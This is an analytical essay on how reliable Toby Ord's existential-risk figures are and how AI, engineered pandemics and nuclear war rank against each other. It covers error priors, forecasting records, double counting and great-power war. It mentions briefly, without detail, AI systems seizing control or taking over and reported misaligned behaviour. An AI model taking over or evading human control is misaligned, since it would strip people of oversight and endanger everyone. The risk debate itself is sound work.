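These thresholds are low. Many people would accept that an estimate for a technology nobody has built could be wrong by a factor of 10, and that alone would put the risk from AI far below the risk from pandemics. But an F of 3 may be too low for pandemics, because Ord's figure for them also depends on future technology. If F is 10 for both, the risk from AI is again three times the risk from pandemics.

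The correction is this severe because of the prior. With an exponent of 1.5, the thresholds rise from 4.6 and 11 to about 6 and 25. With an exponent of 1, which makes every order of magnitude of danger equally common, there is no correction. So the argument depends on whether very dangerous threats are as rare as titotal assumes.

There is little evidence that the total risks from different kinds of threat follow a power law. Power laws fit deaths in wars and terrorist attacks, the energy of asteroid impacts and many other measures of danger over some range, but they describe large and small events of one kind, such as wars. titotal acknowledges this gap and thinks the power-law assumption is the part of the argument most likely to fail.

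The commenter Jack_S objected that the model practically rules out high-probability threats from the start, and the arithmetic supports him. With these settings, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats has a true risk above 1%. Someone who starts from that assumption will conclude that a 10% estimate is wrong.

Another commenter, dan.pandori, thought the whole result arose because the true risks in the simulation were too close together and the errors too large. titotal then tried an exponent of 1.5 and a typical error of about 30-fold. In one example, the true risks differed by seven orders of magnitude, and over many runs the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. This answers the complaint about the spread well, but not Jack_S's, because titotal still assumes that very dangerous threats are rare.

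A 50,000-fold correction would reduce Ord's 10% to 0.0002%, which is also hard to accept given the reasoning behind his figure. If he kept his 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI this century, the chance of then losing control would have to be 1 in 250,000, an extremely confident claim about an unfamiliar technology. But a much smaller correction would move AI out of first place. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, once cut its estimate for deworming about eightfold because the evidence relied heavily on a single trial. The same cut to the AI estimate alone would put it at 1.25%, below engineered pandemics but well above nuclear war.

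Different groups often rank AI near the top, which seems to make a random error less likely. titotal replies that these groups have influenced one another, so an early overestimate could have spread through all of them. Jack_S doubts that this explains the concern of AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who came from other intellectual backgrounds. He also points to recent evidence of AI's cyber capabilities and misaligned behaviour. This evidence supports taking AI risk seriously, but it is much weaker evidence on whether that risk is three times the risk from pandemics.

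### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects more broadly that the published probabilities of extinction from AI are guesses that vary by orders of magnitude. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a theory or a good track record. For asteroids, thousands of small impacts and some physics give a usable estimate, but extinction from AI has no comparable past events and no accepted theory.

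A good forecasting record is weak evidence that someone forecasts rare events accurately. In the essay's thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of seeing the other forecaster come out ahead on a standard logarithmic score, and about a trillion on another common score. The forecaster with the 1% minimum would put the existential risk from nuclear war at 1% or more, at least ten times Ord's figure, and nobody could detect the mistake from past scores.

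Averaging several people's answers may not solve the problem either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the group median was much more accurate than a typical individual on the tournament's short-range questions. Averaging works when individual errors cancel out, but the essay suggests that forecasters of AI risk share a bias towards high numbers, because worried people are more likely to study the subject. Karger and colleagues found some evidence of a related problem. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how high other people's long-range AI forecasts would be. The researchers think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views when the result was unlikely to embarrass them.

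In the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Compared with Ord's figures for the other risks, the first estimate would make AI six times as likely as pandemics to cause such a catastrophe, and the second would make it about as likely as nuclear war.

Some causes of estimation error apply to every risk in the table. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and gives a 5% chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, because a lower number would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can cause the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump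 a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance at each of six stages, but a candidate who survived one stage was more likely to survive the next. A product such as P × q could also be too low if the second factor doesn't fully account for the first. For example, a war that begins despite every precaution may also be unusually destructive.

The essay accepts forecasting as research but argues that a government should not restrict people's freedom, for instance by limiting the release of open AI models, on the basis of numbers it can't justify to them. It favors policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and it predicts that restrictions on AI development would increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a sensible policy should also work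 if the risk turns out to be high.

That reply is persuasive, and it applies to rankings too. A government that divides money between biosecurity, arms control and AI safety has to judge their relative importance, even if it never writes down a number. Rejecting the AI figure also doesn't make the other figures reliable, because the essay's objection about past events applies to recovery after a nuclear war or pandemic as well, since no global civilization has ever collapsed.

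The usual defence of rough numbers is that they contain some information. Someone who has never looked up Tanzania's population still knows that it is more than ten and less than a trillion. Aird valued Ord's table because it lets readers see where they disagree with Ord, but worried that readers might become too attached to the numbers. A break-even value is easier to defend than a precise estimate because it only requires judging whether the true probability is above or below a threshold. On Ord's figures, that judgement is much easier for nuclear war than for pandemics.

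### Catastrophes with more than one cause

The ranking can also change without any change in the risks, if people classify the same catastrophe differently. Suppose that a terrorist uses an AI system to design a pathogen that ends civilization. This could count as an engineered pandemic or as an AI catastrophe. If Ord's 10% includes such cases and they move to the pandemic category, the two risks become equal when the amount moved, x, satisfies

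10% − x = 3.3% + x

so x is 3.3 percentage points, and both risks are 6.7%. That is half the gap, because each point moved lowers one risk and raises the other. A third of Ord's AI risk would have to come from such pandemics. This seems unlikely, since his chapter concentrates on AI systems that seize control, and he may not have included deliberate misuse in the 10% at all.

Risk can also be moved the other way, from pandemics to AI. Ord expected language models to speed up the spread of biotechnology that he already feared, so some of his pandemic risk may involve help from AI. If half of it did, and those cases were counted under AI, AI's risk would be 11.7%, about seven times the 1.7% left for pandemics. A survey of AI-enabled epidemics can therefore support either ranking, depending on whether the reader counts the deaths under AI or pandemics.

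Nuclear war would need a much larger transfer. AI might unsettle nuclear strategy and start a war, but 4.95 percentage points would have to move from AI to nuclear war before the two risks were equal. Nuclear war's existential risk would then be 5.05%, slightly more than Ord's estimate of the chance that a full-scale nuclear war happens at all.

Some catastrophes might appear in two categories. The separate figures in Ord's table add up to about 19%, but his total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 17.8%. The difference between 17.8% and 16.7% is small enough to come from rounding, so the total gives no clear sign of double counting.

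### War as a cause of other risks

Ord's nuclear figure leaves out how war, or the fear of it, makes other catastrophes more likely. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* uses the term "risk factor" for something that affects several other existential risks.

To estimate the size of this effect, Ord asked how much existential risk would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight one another this century, and guessed about a tenth. A tenth of his 16.7% total is 1.7 percentage points, which is consistent with his remark, quoted by Wiblin and colleagues, that great-power war "effectively" poses more than a percentage point of existential risk. The 1.7 points are 17 times his figure for nuclear war alone, but half his pandemic figure and a sixth of his AI figure.

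Part of the 1.7 points is already in the AI figure, because great-power war may make an AI catastrophe more likely. If all 1.7 points were in the AI figure and were counted under war instead, AI would still have 8.3% and war 1.7%. For the two to tie, war would have to account for 30% of total existential risk if its whole contribution were subtracted from the AI figure, or 60% if none of it were.

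80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* separately estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century. Adding the top of that range to Ord's 1.7 points gives 3.7%, though this counts some risk twice because his guess also includes direct effects. War would then rank slightly above engineered pandemics but well below AI.

Comparing war as a risk factor with AI as a single hazard also makes war look relatively more important. If a war speeds up an AI race and the resulting system takes over, preventing either the war or the system would have prevented the catastrophe. The same percentage points can therefore be counted under both causes, and the contributions can add up to more than the total risk. AI should be counted as a risk factor too, since it may help people make pathogens or make nuclear crises harder to control. If a third of Ord's pandemic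 risk depended on help from AI, removing AI would eliminate 11.1 percentage points of existential risk instead of 10.
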